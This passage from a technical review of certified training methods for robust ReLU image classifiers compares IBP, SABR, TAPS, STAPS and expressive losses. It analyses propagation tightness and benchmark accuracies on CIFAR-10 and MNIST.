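In the small network, the attack ends at x₁ = 1 or x₁ = −1, where the margin is 1. With λ = 0.1 and the attack at x₁ = 1, the small box covers x₁ from 0.8 to 1. IBP bounds z to [0.35, 0.55] and the margin to at least 0.95, which is close to its true minimum. This lower bound on the margin falls to 0.5 at λ = 0.5 and to −0.5 at λ = 1. Up to λ = 1/3, each increase of 0.1 in λ lowers the bound by 0.05, because z stays positive and ReLU(−z) is zero. After that, both ReLUs are unstable, and each increase of 0.1 lowers the bound by 0.2.

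Müller and colleagues proved a general version of this for a ReLU layer. If the centres of the incoming intervals lie a given distance below zero more often than the same distance above it, the average outgoing width grows more than proportionally with the incoming width. This condition is plausible for trained networks, in which most ReLUs are off. Halving the incoming widths therefore more than halves the average outgoing width of such a layer, and the effect compounds with depth.

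The SABR loss approximates the worst-case loss over the full box with an upper bound on the loss over a smaller box inside it, placed around a point found by an adversarial attack. If the small box does not contain the worst point, the SABR loss can fall below the true worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also multiplies the IBP bounds by 0.8 before every ReLU, so there the loss is not a guaranteed upper bound even for the small box.

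Müller and colleagues tested whether the smaller box weakens the conflict with accuracy. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the training loss and the ordinary loss, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. At 2/255, the average was 0.56 for an IBP-trained network and 0.81 for a SABR-trained one with λ = 0.05. The two values come from different networks, so part of the gap may reflect their different weights.

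When unstable neurons were counted using IBP bounds over the full box, their share was 1.2% for IBP training, 3.7% for SABR and 65.5% for PGD training. The PGD figure is probably too high, since IBP bounds are very loose on a PGD-trained network, but the SABR network would still be far easier to verify than the PGD one.

There is thin evidence that the idea also works outside classification. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) reports a preliminary test on variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them. Using a box with one tenth the radius reduced the baseline error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 0.0062 to 0.0054, but the certified error only from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

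### TAPS and STAPS: interval bounds for the early layers

IBP errors accumulate from layer to layer, so another option is to stop IBP partway through the network. TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks), by Mao and colleagues, splits the network in two. IBP propagates the full perturbation box through the early layers to produce a box of hidden values. PGD then searches this box for the values that most worsen the output of the remaining layers.

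If the small network is split at z, IBP gives the box [−1, 1], and the attack finds the lowest margin, 0.5, at either end. Full IBP gives −0.5, and the true worst-case margin is 1. The attack removes the error that IBP makes in the last layers, but the error from the first layers remains. As in COLT, the relaxation can make the loss too high and the attack can make it too low, so the result may be above or below the true worst-case loss.

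TAPS runs a separate attack for each rival class because a single attack on the cross-entropy loss can overlook a misclassification. For example, with two rival classes, a point with margins of −0.1 and 3 is misclassified and has a loss of 0.77. An attack that maximises the loss would instead return a correctly classified point with margins of 0.1 against both rivals, because its loss is 1.03. When only the last ReLU layer came after the split, training with a single attack collapsed, while training with separate attacks worked.

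COLT had to freeze the early layers because it had no gradient for them. The attack returns a point in the hidden box, and training the early layers requires knowing how this point moves when the limits of the box move. Strictly, a coordinate of the point moves with a limit only if it lies exactly on that limit. This rule would give most coordinates a zero gradient, and the gradient would change abruptly when a coordinate reached the edge. Mao and colleagues replace it with an invented gradient, which they call a gradient connector. The influence of a limit on a coordinate is 1 at the limit, 0.5 a quarter of the way across the interval, and 0 from the midpoint on. The connector allows all layers to train together.

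The final objective is the TAPS loss multiplied by the IBP loss, so an image contributes little if either loss is small. The product neither estimates nor bounds the worst-case loss, since two losses of 0.1 give a product of 0.01. Mao and colleagues also vary how much weight the gradient gives to the TAPS factor. The table gives accuracies in per cent and the average time to verify an image on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

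| Training loss | Standard | Adversarial | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP only | 97.6 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| Product, TAPS weight 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| Product, TAPS weight 10 | 98.25 | 94.43 | 93.02 | 15.7 |
| Product, TAPS weight 20 | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
| TAPS only | 98.5 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

A moderate weight improves on IBP in all three accuracies. Without the IBP factor, the network is at least as accurate and withstands attack just as well, but the verifier can certify hardly any of that robustness. (The last two rows cover only part of the test set because verification was so slow.) This design therefore needs some pressure from IBP, even though the TAPS loss already contains interval bounds for the early layers.

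The best place to split the network depends on the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, moving more layers to the attacked part raised standard and adversarial accuracy. Certified accuracy, measured with a branch-and-bound verifier, also rose until the attacked part became large. At 8/255, certified accuracy was highest with only one ReLU layer in the attacked part.

STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by propagating SABR's small box, rather than the full input box, through the early layers. Mao and colleagues reason that a small box still grows with depth, so SABR may restrict the early layers too little and the late ones too much, whereas TAPS loosens the restriction on only the late layers. On CIFAR-10, STAPS did better than TAPS at 2/255, but at 8/255 its standard accuracy was three points higher and its certified accuracy half a point lower.

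### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, asked whether any of this machinery is necessary. They suggested that the successful methods owe their results to a simple property, which they call expressivity. A family of losses L_α, with α between 0 and 1, is expressive if

- L_α is never below the adversarial loss and never above the IBP loss
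- L_α is continuous in α and never falls as α rises
- L₀ is the adversarial loss and L₁ is the IBP loss.

"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" proves that SABR is expressive, with λ in the role of α. SABR's small boxes are nested, so increasing λ can only loosen the bounds. IBP-R is not expressive, because no setting of its parameters produces the IBP loss.

To test the idea, they built three expressive losses that are about as simple as possible. Let m_adv be the margins at an attacked point and m_IBP the IBP lower bounds on the margins, with one entry per rival class. Let L(m) be the cross-entropy loss for margins m. The losses are

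CC-IBP: L((1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP)

MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L(m_adv) + α · L(m_IBP)

Exp-IBP: L(m_adv)^(1−α) · L(m_IBP)^α

CC-IBP averages the margins and then computes the loss, MTL-IBP averages the losses, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses.

With two classes there is one margin, m, and the loss is L(m) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the adversarial margin is 2, the IBP margin is −4 and α is 0.25. The two losses are then L(2) ≈ 0.13 and L(−4) ≈ 4.02. CC-IBP mixes the margins to get 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · (−4) = 0.5, so its loss is L(0.5) ≈ 0.47. MTL-IBP mixes the losses to get 0.75 · 0.13 + 0.25 · 4.02 ≈ 1.10. Exp-IBP gives about 0.30.

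The MTL-IBP loss is never smaller than the CC-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins. A straight line between two points on its curve therefore never passes below the curve. At the mixed margin of 0.5, the CC-IBP loss is the height of the curve and the MTL-IBP loss is the height of the line. The two losses are equal at α = 0 and α = 1, where the line meets the curve. The Exp-IBP loss is also never larger than the MTL-IBP loss, because the weighted geometric mean of two positive numbers cannot exceed their weighted arithmetic mean.

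For α below 1, all three losses lie between a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which can itself fall anywhere in that range. If the true smallest margin in the example is 1, the worst-case loss is 0.31, which CC-IBP and MTL-IBP overestimate and Exp-IBP slightly underestimates. If the true margin is −1, the worst-case loss is 1.31, and all three underestimate it.

The losses also differ in how strongly they penalise loose IBP bounds. The table shows how fast each loss falls as the IBP margin rises from −4, again with α = 0.25.

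| Loss | Adversarial margin 2 | Adversarial margin 6 |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.094 | 0.007 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.018 | 0.001 |

MTL-IBP applies the same pressure to tighten the IBP bounds whether or not the network comfortably resists the attack. CC-IBP applies almost none once the network does, so it allows loose bounds on such images. With α = 0.01 and an adversarial margin of 2, the mixed margin (0.99 × the adversarial margin + 0.01 × the IBP margin) stays positive until the IBP margin drops to −198.

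Earlier work had also mixed losses. Gowal and colleagues had moved gradually during training from the ordinary loss to an equal mixture of the ordinary and IBP losses. Fan and Li had tried the MTL-IBP formula with α fixed at 0.5, as a baseline for AdvIBP. De Palma and colleagues kept α constant during training and tuned it for each dataset and radius, sometimes to values below 0.01.

### Published results on CIFAR-10

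The table gives standard and certified accuracy in per cent, as first published between 2020 and 2023. The IBP row comes from Shi and colleagues (2021).

| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| COLT | 78.4 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 27.5 |
| IBP-R | 78.19 | 61.97 | 51.43 | 27.87 |
| SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
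| TAPS | 75.09 | 61.56 | 49.76 | 35.10 |
| STAPS | 79.76 | 62.98 | 52.82 | 34.65 |
| CC-IBP | 80.09 | 63.78 | 53.71 | 35.27 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | 53.35 | 35.44 |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61 | 61.65 | 53.97 | 35.04 |

At 2/255, every method that uses interval bounds only in part beat IBP by a wide margin in both standard and certified accuracy. Some of the gap has other causes, since a version of IBP on a network twice as wide later reached 68.06% standard and 56.18% certified accuracy. At 8/255, the gain was almost entirely in standard accuracy. The best methods stayed near 35% certified accuracy, and COLT and IBP-R, which leave the IBP loss out of their objectives, scored well below that.

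Small differences between rows in the table mean little. Four runs of CC-IBP at 8/255 had certified accuracies between 34.73% and 35.34%, a range that includes half of the other methods in the table. The papers also used different verifiers and sometimes different networks. De Palma and colleagues tuned their settings on the test images, which tends to inflate the results. They describe this as seemingly standard practice in the field. Later comparisons retuned the methods under common conditions. Expressive losses have nonetheless remained the starting point for newer work. De Palma, for example, adds distillation from an adversarially trained network to CC-IBP.

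At the small radius, 2/255, the attack matters as much as the interval bounds. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked point with the original image and raised α to compensate, CC-IBP's certified accuracy fell from 63.78% to 38.80%. At 8/255, the same change lowered it by only two percentage points.

### The best share of IBP

De Palma and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 over a range of α and evaluated each on the first 1,000 test images. Standard accuracy fell steadily as α rose, at both perturbation radii and for all three losses. Certified accuracy under branch and bound followed no single pattern. In some settings it rose and then fell, because the network became easier to verify but less accurate.

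At 2/255, the best compromise between standard and certified accuracy was at an α of about 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and about 0.1 for Exp-IBP, which was very sensitive to the value. This order agrees with the rates in the example, where a given α has the most effect in MTL-IBP and the least in Exp-IBP. At 8/255, the best compromise was near 0.5 for all three. Raising α further could still increase certified accuracy slightly. In a separate experiment with CC-IBP, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 changed certified accuracy from 35.11% to 35.29% but reduced standard accuracy from 53.62% to 51.45%.

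For CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, the amount of IBP that works best therefore differs by a factor of 50 or more between the two radii. The networks trained at the two radii differ just as much. The table shows the share of test images that each of three verifiers certified on the CC-IBP networks with the best published results. The middle column uses the better of the CROWN and IBP bounds.

| Radius | IBP | CROWN or IBP | Branch and bound |
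|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.00 | 52.37 | 63.78 |
| 8/255 | 34.02 | 34.02 | 35.27 |

At 2/255, the training objective included a small IBP term. Branch and bound certified almost two thirds of the images on the resulting network, but its IBP bounds were still too loose to certify any. At 8/255, IBP alone certified nearly as many images as branch and bound, even though the IBP term made up only half of the objective.

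Tuning also explains much of the progress on harder datasets. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Müller and colleagues trained SABR with λ = 0.4 and reported 28.85% standard and 20.46% certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 and strengthened the penalty on large weights, and SABR reached 38.68% and 25.85%. CC-IBP reached 38.61% and 26.39%.

### Closeness to the worst-case loss

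Müller and colleagues attributed SABR's success to its more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss, and Mao and colleagues designed TAPS to estimate that loss more accurately still. On a small network for MNIST, where mixed-integer linear programming could compute the exact worst case, the average error of TAPS's estimate was about a fifth of SABR's. But TAPS had lower standard and certified accuracy than SABR on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

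De Palma and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They trained CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with five values of α for each radius. For 100 of the remaining images, they estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class. They then chose α once to minimise the average difference between the training loss and this estimate, and once to minimise the sum of the standard loss and the estimate. Finally, they retrained with the chosen values on all the training images. The table gives standard and certified accuracy on the test set.

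| Radius | Loss | α for closest estimate | Accuracies | α for lowest losses | Accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.003 | 81.93 / 61.12 | 0.01 | 79.95 / 63.70 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.003 | 79.86 / 62.43 | 0.007 | 79.26 / 63.33 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.003 | 81.48 / 60.01 | 0.01 | 79.69 / 63.33 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.7 | 51.45 / 35.29 | 0.5 | 53.62 / 35.11 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 |
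| 8/255 | SABR | 0.7 | 51.95 / 35.01 | 0.4 | 57.23 / 33.47 |

The settings with the lowest losses also gave the closest estimates of the worst-case loss in only one case out of six. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the lowest-loss settings overestimated the worst-case loss and gave higher certified accuracy than the settings with the closest estimates. At 8/255, the lowest-loss settings underestimated the worst-case loss.

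The result at 2/255 is more secure. Branch and bound stopped after 15 seconds, so its figure is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A training loss above that figure must exceed the true worst-case loss, but one below it might be closer to the true value than the figure is. No network in the table beats its counterpart on both accuracies, and De Palma and colleagues rank them by the sum of the two, which is one of many possible choices. The experiment shows that the training loss's closeness to the worst-case loss is a poor guide for choosing α, but not that a worse estimate gives a better network in every respect.

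SABR's results at 2/255 also count against the original explanation. For this experiment, De Palma and colleagues placed SABR's small boxes within a radius of 4.2/255, so a box could lie entirely outside the region that the verifier checks. SABR still did slightly better than in its original publication.

One likely reason is that the worst-case loss measures robustness, not verifiability. The network that Mao and colleagues trained with the TAPS loss alone withstood attack on 94.5% of the images, so its worst-case loss was probably low on most of them, yet the verifier certified only 17.5%. Training on even a perfect estimate of the worst-case loss would not discourage such networks. Training on an overestimate from loose interval bounds does, because tightening the bounds lowers the loss. This fits the results at 2/255 well, but it does not explain why the settings with the lowest losses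 at 8/255 gave underestimates.

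## Experiments: is tightness necessary or sufficient for certified accuracy

The most successful training losses contain only a small share of IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255, but a large share at 8/255. If IBP works by tightening a network's bounds, networks trained at the two radii should differ in propagation tightness, τ. Mao and colleagues measured τ on trained networks to see how it relates to accuracy, and Mao, Balauca and Vechev extended the measurements to more training methods in *CTBENCH*.

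Both groups measured local tightness, which ignores the neurons that are off at a given image and treats the rest of the network as linear. Its error was at most a few per cent on three-layer networks. The error could be larger on a deep network with loose bounds, because the IBP bounds then allow many inactive neurons to switch on, and the resulting box includes paths that the local estimate leaves out. This could matter when comparing a τ of 0.95 with one of 0.98, but it hardly matters when two networks differ in τ by a factor of ten or a hundred, as many of those below do.

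### Tightness and the perturbation radius

Mao and colleagues trained three-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with IBP, SABR and PGD, at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05 on a colour scale of 0 to 1. They tested each network at its own training radius with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses multi-neuron relaxations, and allowed 200 seconds per image.

With IBP and SABR, tightness τ rose with the radius until it reached 0.98, where IBP bounds were almost exact. With PGD, it barely changed. The regularisation needed for high tightness severely reduced standard accuracy. Tighter networks had lower certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and higher from 0.01 upwards.

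A linear network shows why the radius should matter. Let m be the margin at the unperturbed image, and let s be the rate at which the smallest margin in the box falls as ε grows. The smallest margin is then m − sε, but IBP computes m − sε/τ. The image is robust if sε < m, and IBP can prove it only if

τ > sε/m.

If m is 2 and s is 50, the smallest margin at ε = 2/255 is about 1.61, and IBP succeeds if τ is above 0.20. At 8/255 the image is still robust, with a smallest margin of 0.43, but τ has to be above 0.78. The tightness that IBP needs grows in proportion to the radius. Branch and bound can certify the image with less tightness, and training at a larger radius also changes m and s, so the formula does not predict where the effect on certified accuracy should reverse.

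The smallest radii in the sweep are a weak test. A radius of 0.00001 is about 1/400 of one colour step, so certified accuracy should be close to standard accuracy for any network the verifier can handle. The sweep is inconclusive at the common benchmark radius of 2/255 (about 0.0078), which falls between the two ranges.

### The size of the propagated box

Mao and colleagues tested 2/255 directly in a second experiment. They trained the usual seven-layer network with SABR and varied λ, the relative size of the box to which SABR applies IBP. As they lowered λ from 1, which is plain IBP training, τ dropped sharply, and standard and certified accuracy both improved. Both kept improving until λ = 0.4, where τ fell below 0.5.

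This is the best-controlled of the experiments, since the dataset, architecture, radius and verifier all stay the same. It shows that at 2/255 full IBP training produces more tightness than certification needs, but it doesn't establish 0.5 as a threshold. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tuned λ to 0.1 at this radius. Their SABR network has a certified accuracy of 63.61% under branch and bound, although IBP can certify only 12.12% of the images.

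Too little tightness can also hurt certified accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, weakening the regularisation of SABR, STAPS or MTL-IBP at 2/255 first raised both standard and certified accuracy. Weakening it further kept raising standard accuracy but severely reduced certified accuracy. For STAPS, which runs IBP through the early layers and an attack through the rest, Mao and colleagues varied the number of ReLU layers in the attacked part. More attacked layers lowered τ and raised both accuracies, though the effect was smaller than with SABR. One reason is that STAPS with no attacked ReLU layers is the same as SABR, so the sweep started from a network that was already less tight than an IBP-trained one.

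To separate the effect of the perturbation radius ε from that of the box size, the same group trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with three values of λ and many values of ε, and plotted τ against λε, the radius of the box that IBP propagates. The three curves nearly coincided, so a SABR network trained at ε = 0.02 with λ = 0.2 should be about as tight as an IBP network trained at ε = 0.004, even though it has to withstand perturbations five times as large. The pattern was similar on MNIST, except at radii above 0.2. For the same λε, smaller values of ε gave slightly tighter networks.

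A larger radius alone does not force a network to have tight bounds. PGD-trained networks stay loose at every radius, and SABR networks become tight only as the box inside their loss grows. Bounds tighten when the training loss includes more IBP, and the researcher chooses how much to include. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev tuned SABR at 2/255 to use a training radius of 3/255 and λ = 0.1, which gives a box of radius 0.3/255. At 8/255, they used λ = 0.7, which gives a box of radius 5.6/255, almost nineteen times as large.

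### Depth and width

The theory of linear networks predicts that random initial weights give looser bounds in wider networks and much looser ones in deeper networks. IBP training then has to remove more looseness, and Mao and colleagues expected this to harm deep networks more than wide ones. They trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with IBP and recorded the share of training images that IBP could certify. They used training images to see how well the network can fit the data under the IBP loss, regardless of how well it generalises.

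A deeper network should be able to fit more, but this share peaked at seven layers and then dropped. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and rose afterwards. Mao and colleagues conclude that beyond seven layers the stronger regularisation outweighs the added capacity. That is plausible, but plain convolutional networks often become harder to train with depth even under an ordinary loss, so tightness may not be the cause of the drop.

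Width behaved differently. From half to sixteen times the usual width, the share of certified training images kept increasing, with diminishing returns, while τ gradually fell. A fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1, shows the same trend on test images:

| Neurons per layer | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
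| 100 | 85.70 | 67.71 | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42 | 73.77 | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31 | 79.89 | 0.803 |

Certified accuracy rises by twelve points as τ falls, but the lower tightness may not be the cause, because a wider network can also represent more functions. The result does show that the tightest IBP-trained network does not always have the highest certified accuracy.

The gains were much smaller on the seven-layer network. The next table gives standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the usual width and twice that width.

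| Radius | Method | Usual width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.93 / 55.85 | 68.06 / 56.18 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43 / 60.87 | 80.46 / 62.03 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 79.89 / 63.28 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 47.35 / 34.17 | 47.83 / 33.98 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 50.78 / 34.12 | 51.56 / 34.95 |

Mao and colleagues write that the extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but accuracy fell slightly for IBP at 8/255. They also point out that the gains, though small, are comparable to those from several years of new training methods. Comparisons between methods can therefore be misleading if the networks differ in width.

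### Tightness across training methods

Comparing training methods that use different amounts of IBP gives the widest range of τ. Mao and colleagues did this on a four-layer network used in earlier work on COLT and IBP-R. COLT does not use IBP, and IBP-R uses it only in a penalty on unstable neurons. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent.

| Radius | Method | Tightness | Standard | Certified |
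|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | not given |
| 2/255 | COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 69.3 | not given |
| 8/255 | COLT | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

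At both radii, standard accuracy falls every time τ rises, but certified accuracy does not consistently rise or fall with τ. At 2/255, the IBP network is almost ninety times as tight as the COLT network, but its certified accuracy is more than nine points lower. At 8/255, the IBP network is seventeen times as tight, and its certified accuracy is about four points higher.

At 8/255, the SABR and IBP networks have nearly the same tightness and the same certified accuracy, but their standard accuracies differ by six points. Near its maximum, τ is evidently a poor measure of how much the regularisation reduces accuracy.

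Mao and colleagues took the accuracies of COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications, and the COLT figures differ slightly from the 60.5% and 27.5% first published. Different verifiers probably explain little of the nine-point gap at 2/255. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the branch-and-bound verifier that De Palma and colleagues use. Their results differed on only 15 of 10,000 test images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. COLT's original results came from mixed-integer programming, which this comparison did not include.

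The choice of network matters more. On the four-layer network at 2/255, IBP-R's certified accuracy is over four points higher than SABR's, but on the seven-layer network of the usual width it is two points lower. The ranking of the methods with low and moderate τ therefore depends on the architecture. IBP, which has the highest τ, has the lowest certified accuracy on both networks.

*CTBENCH* removes some of these differences by training and tuning six methods with the same code base, architecture and verifier. It plots certified accuracy against τ for MNIST and CIFAR-10, each at a small and a large radius. At the small radii (0.1 and 2/255), it reports a "perfectly negative correlation", and the best networks had τ close to 0. At the large radii (0.3 and 8/255), all networks were much tighter, and τ had no clear relation to certified accuracy. Some networks had similar τ but quite different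 certified accuracy.

"Perfectly" is too strong for MNIST, where all six certified accuracies lie between 98.21% and 98.52%. STAPS is ahead of SABR in the main benchmark (98.47% against 98.40%) but behind it when averaged over three runs (98.38% against 98.42%). The relation is better supported on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the three-run averages were 55.32% for IBP and 63.62% for SABR, with standard deviations of 0.68 and 0.22 points.

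Even there, the methods differ in more than tightness. The tuned SABR network was trained at a larger radius than the IBP network, and the ordinary loss made up 30% of its robust-training objective but none of IBP's. The penalty on large weights was five times as strong for STAPS as for IBP. Any of these choices could affect certified accuracy without acting through τ, so the correlation does not prove that lower tightness causes the improvement. The sweep over λ is better evidence of causation because it changed only one setting, but λ also determines how closely the loss resembles adversarial training.

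### Tight bounds without robustness

A network with exact IBP bounds can still fail to be robust, as lowering the constant in the repaired example showed. Large weights can also cause this, because rescaling them does not change τ.

The version with h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₁ and margin = h₁ + h₂ + 3 is robust for x₁ in [−1, 1]. Multiplying its first-layer weights by ten changes the margin to 20x₁ + 3. IBP is still exact, but the margin now ranges from −17 to 23 over the same interval. The network is as confident as before at the unperturbed input, x₁ = 0, yet it is robust only for radii below 0.15. Robustness falls because the constant 3 does not grow with the weights. Without biases, larger weights would increase the margin at the unperturbed input by the same factor as the box, and robustness would not change.

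Tight bounds make verification easy. In *CTBENCH*, the IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 withstood attack on 56.10% of test images and the verifier certified 55.99%, which left only 0.11% of the test set undecided. The MTL-IBP network withstood attack on 67.69% and was certified on 64.41%. This left 3.28% undecided, but its certified accuracy was still higher because it was robust on many more images. A better verifier or tighter bounds would certify almost no additional images for an IBP-trained network at this radius, so the network would have to become more robust to raise its certified accuracy.

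The experiments only partly support the weaker claim that tightening the bounds of a network that already trains well will raise its certified accuracy. At 2/255, the sweep over λ contradicts this claim for most of the range, since certified accuracy fell as λ rose from 0.4 to 1. At 8/255, the evidence is mixed. SABR and IBP have much tighter bounds than COLT and IBP-R and higher certified accuracy, but going from SABR to IBP does not raise certified accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by six points.

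### Certification with loose bounds at small radii

Whether tightness is necessary depends on the degree. The results at 2/255 show that τ does not have to be close to 1. COLT reached 60.7% certified accuracy with a τ of 0.009, so its IBP boxes were typically about a hundred times too wide.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev's results on the seven-layer network support the same conclusion, using one verifier throughout. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that three verifiers certified at 2/255. CROWN-IBP is both a verifier and a training method here.

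| Training method | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

From top to bottom, the share certified by IBP falls at every step while the share certified by MN-BaB rises. IBP certifies almost nothing on the MTL-IBP network, where MN-BaB certifies its largest share. The share certified by IBP is only a rough substitute for τ because it also depends on the size of the margins, but the plots in *CTBENCH* show the same order for τ itself.

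These results are still consistent with a more modest claim, that a network needs somewhat tighter bounds than adversarial training gives it. In the comparison on the four-layer network at 2/255, COLT's bounds are nine times as tight as PGD's, and IBP-R's are thirty-three times as tight. Mao and colleagues suggest that this slight increase in tightness may help certification. Adversarial training alone is certainly not enough for high certified accuracy. De Palma trained a seven-layer network with PGD at 2/255. It withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.26% of the test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500.

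It is unclear whether the missing property is tightness, because COLT and IBP-R both penalise unstable neurons. A network with fewer unstable neurons can be easier to certify for that reason alone, and a somewhat higher τ might be a side effect. One could test this by raising the τ of a PGD-trained network without changing its number of unstable neurons, or by changing that number while keeping τ fixed.

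At radii below about 0.005, even the modest claim looks doubtful for small networks. In the radius sweep, the three-layer networks with lower τ had higher certified accuracy at these radii, and PGD had hardly raised τ. Few neurons can switch within such a small box, and a small network has few to begin with, so branch and bound may finish in time however loose the IBP bounds are. How tight the bounds must be for certification seems to depend on network size, verifier strength and radius.

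### The unresolved case of large radii

At 8/255, every network in these comparisons with a certified accuracy above 30% was also tight. This is not strong evidence that tightness is necessary, because researchers have hardly tried to train and certify good networks with loose bounds at this radius.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev tuned MTL-IBP with IBP shares of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 at 2/255, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at 8/255. This saved computation and was reasonable, since De Palma and colleagues had swept a wider range and also found the best compromise near 0.5. But it left the benchmark with no MTL-IBP network at 8/255 that has a small share of IBP. The certified accuracies also vary too little for τ to explain much. Five of the six methods lie between 35.11% and 35.41%, while the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.18 to 0.62 points. Only CROWN-IBP, at 32.59%, is clearly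 lower.

COLT and IBP-R produce loose networks at 8/255, and their certified accuracy is three to four points lower than that of SABR and IBP. These networks may be robust on just as many images but too loose for the verifier to prove it, which would suggest that tightness is necessary. Alternatively, they may be less robust. Certified accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. The network that Balauca and colleagues trained with DeepPoly at this radius was less robust, so tighter IBP bounds alone would not have helped it.

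The tight networks have the same limitation. In *CTBENCH* at 8/255, the IBP network withstood attack on 35.48% of the images and the SABR network on 36.11%, each less than one percentage point above its certified accuracy. De Palma used adversarial training on a network of the same architecture, which withstood attack on 41.62% of the images, but the verifier certified none of the first 500. So networks of this size can probably be more robust at 8/255 than any that a verifier can currently certify. No one has yet shown whether a training method could make such a network verifiable while leaving its IBP bounds loose.

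De Palma tried to transfer some of this robustness by training certified networks to imitate the hidden features of adversarially trained ones. At 2/255, this raised the certified accuracy of CC-IBP from 63.51% to 64.43%, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, it raised standard accuracy by about one point, but certified accuracy only from 34.89% to 35.05%, well within the uncertainty of either figure. The certified networks kept the large share of IBP in their loss, so the experiment did not test whether they needed that large share.

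Experiments with CROWN-IBP suggest that IBP becomes more useful as the radius grows. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to choose how far training should shift from the CROWN-IBP bound to plain IBP. They found that the tighter bound should keep a larger share until the end of training at 2/255, whereas its share had to fall almost to zero at 8/255. This agrees with the experiments of Lee and colleagues. For plain IBP at 8/255, training at a larger radius than the test radius also raised certified accuracy. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, a larger IBP box makes a network tighter.

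Both findings are consistent with tightness being necessary, but the smoothness of the IBP loss could explain the first, and the second could arise because training at a larger radius also pushes a network to be robust over a larger region. The search also favoured tight networks. Running branch and bound on every candidate would have taken too long, so Kaulen and colleagues ranked the candidates by how many images IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN could certify. This ranking would disadvantage a network like the MTL-IBP one in the last table, on which CROWN-IBP certified only 23.31% of the images while MN-BaB certified 64.41%.

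Lipschitz networks can also be certified at 8/255, without interval bounds. Their architecture limits how much the outputs can change when the input changes by a given amount, so a sufficiently large margin at the unperturbed image proves robustness. De Palma notes that these networks do better than ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at this radius, and suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations there. The theorem of Baader, Mirman and Vechev implies that such a limitation could not apply to ReLU networks of every size, but it could well apply to those that researchers are able to train. Tight IBP bounds are therefore not necessary for certified robustness at 8/255 in general, but whether a ReLU network of practical size needs them is still open.

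## Benchmark comparisons: what certification costs in accuracy

The experiments on tightness compared certified networks with one another. Measuring how much accuracy certified training loses requires a comparison with networks trained without it, and the published figures are unreliable for this. Most papers copied the results of older methods from earlier publications, even when the verifier or time limit differed. A new method could therefore score higher simply because its inventors had tuned it more carefully.

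### One network and one verifier

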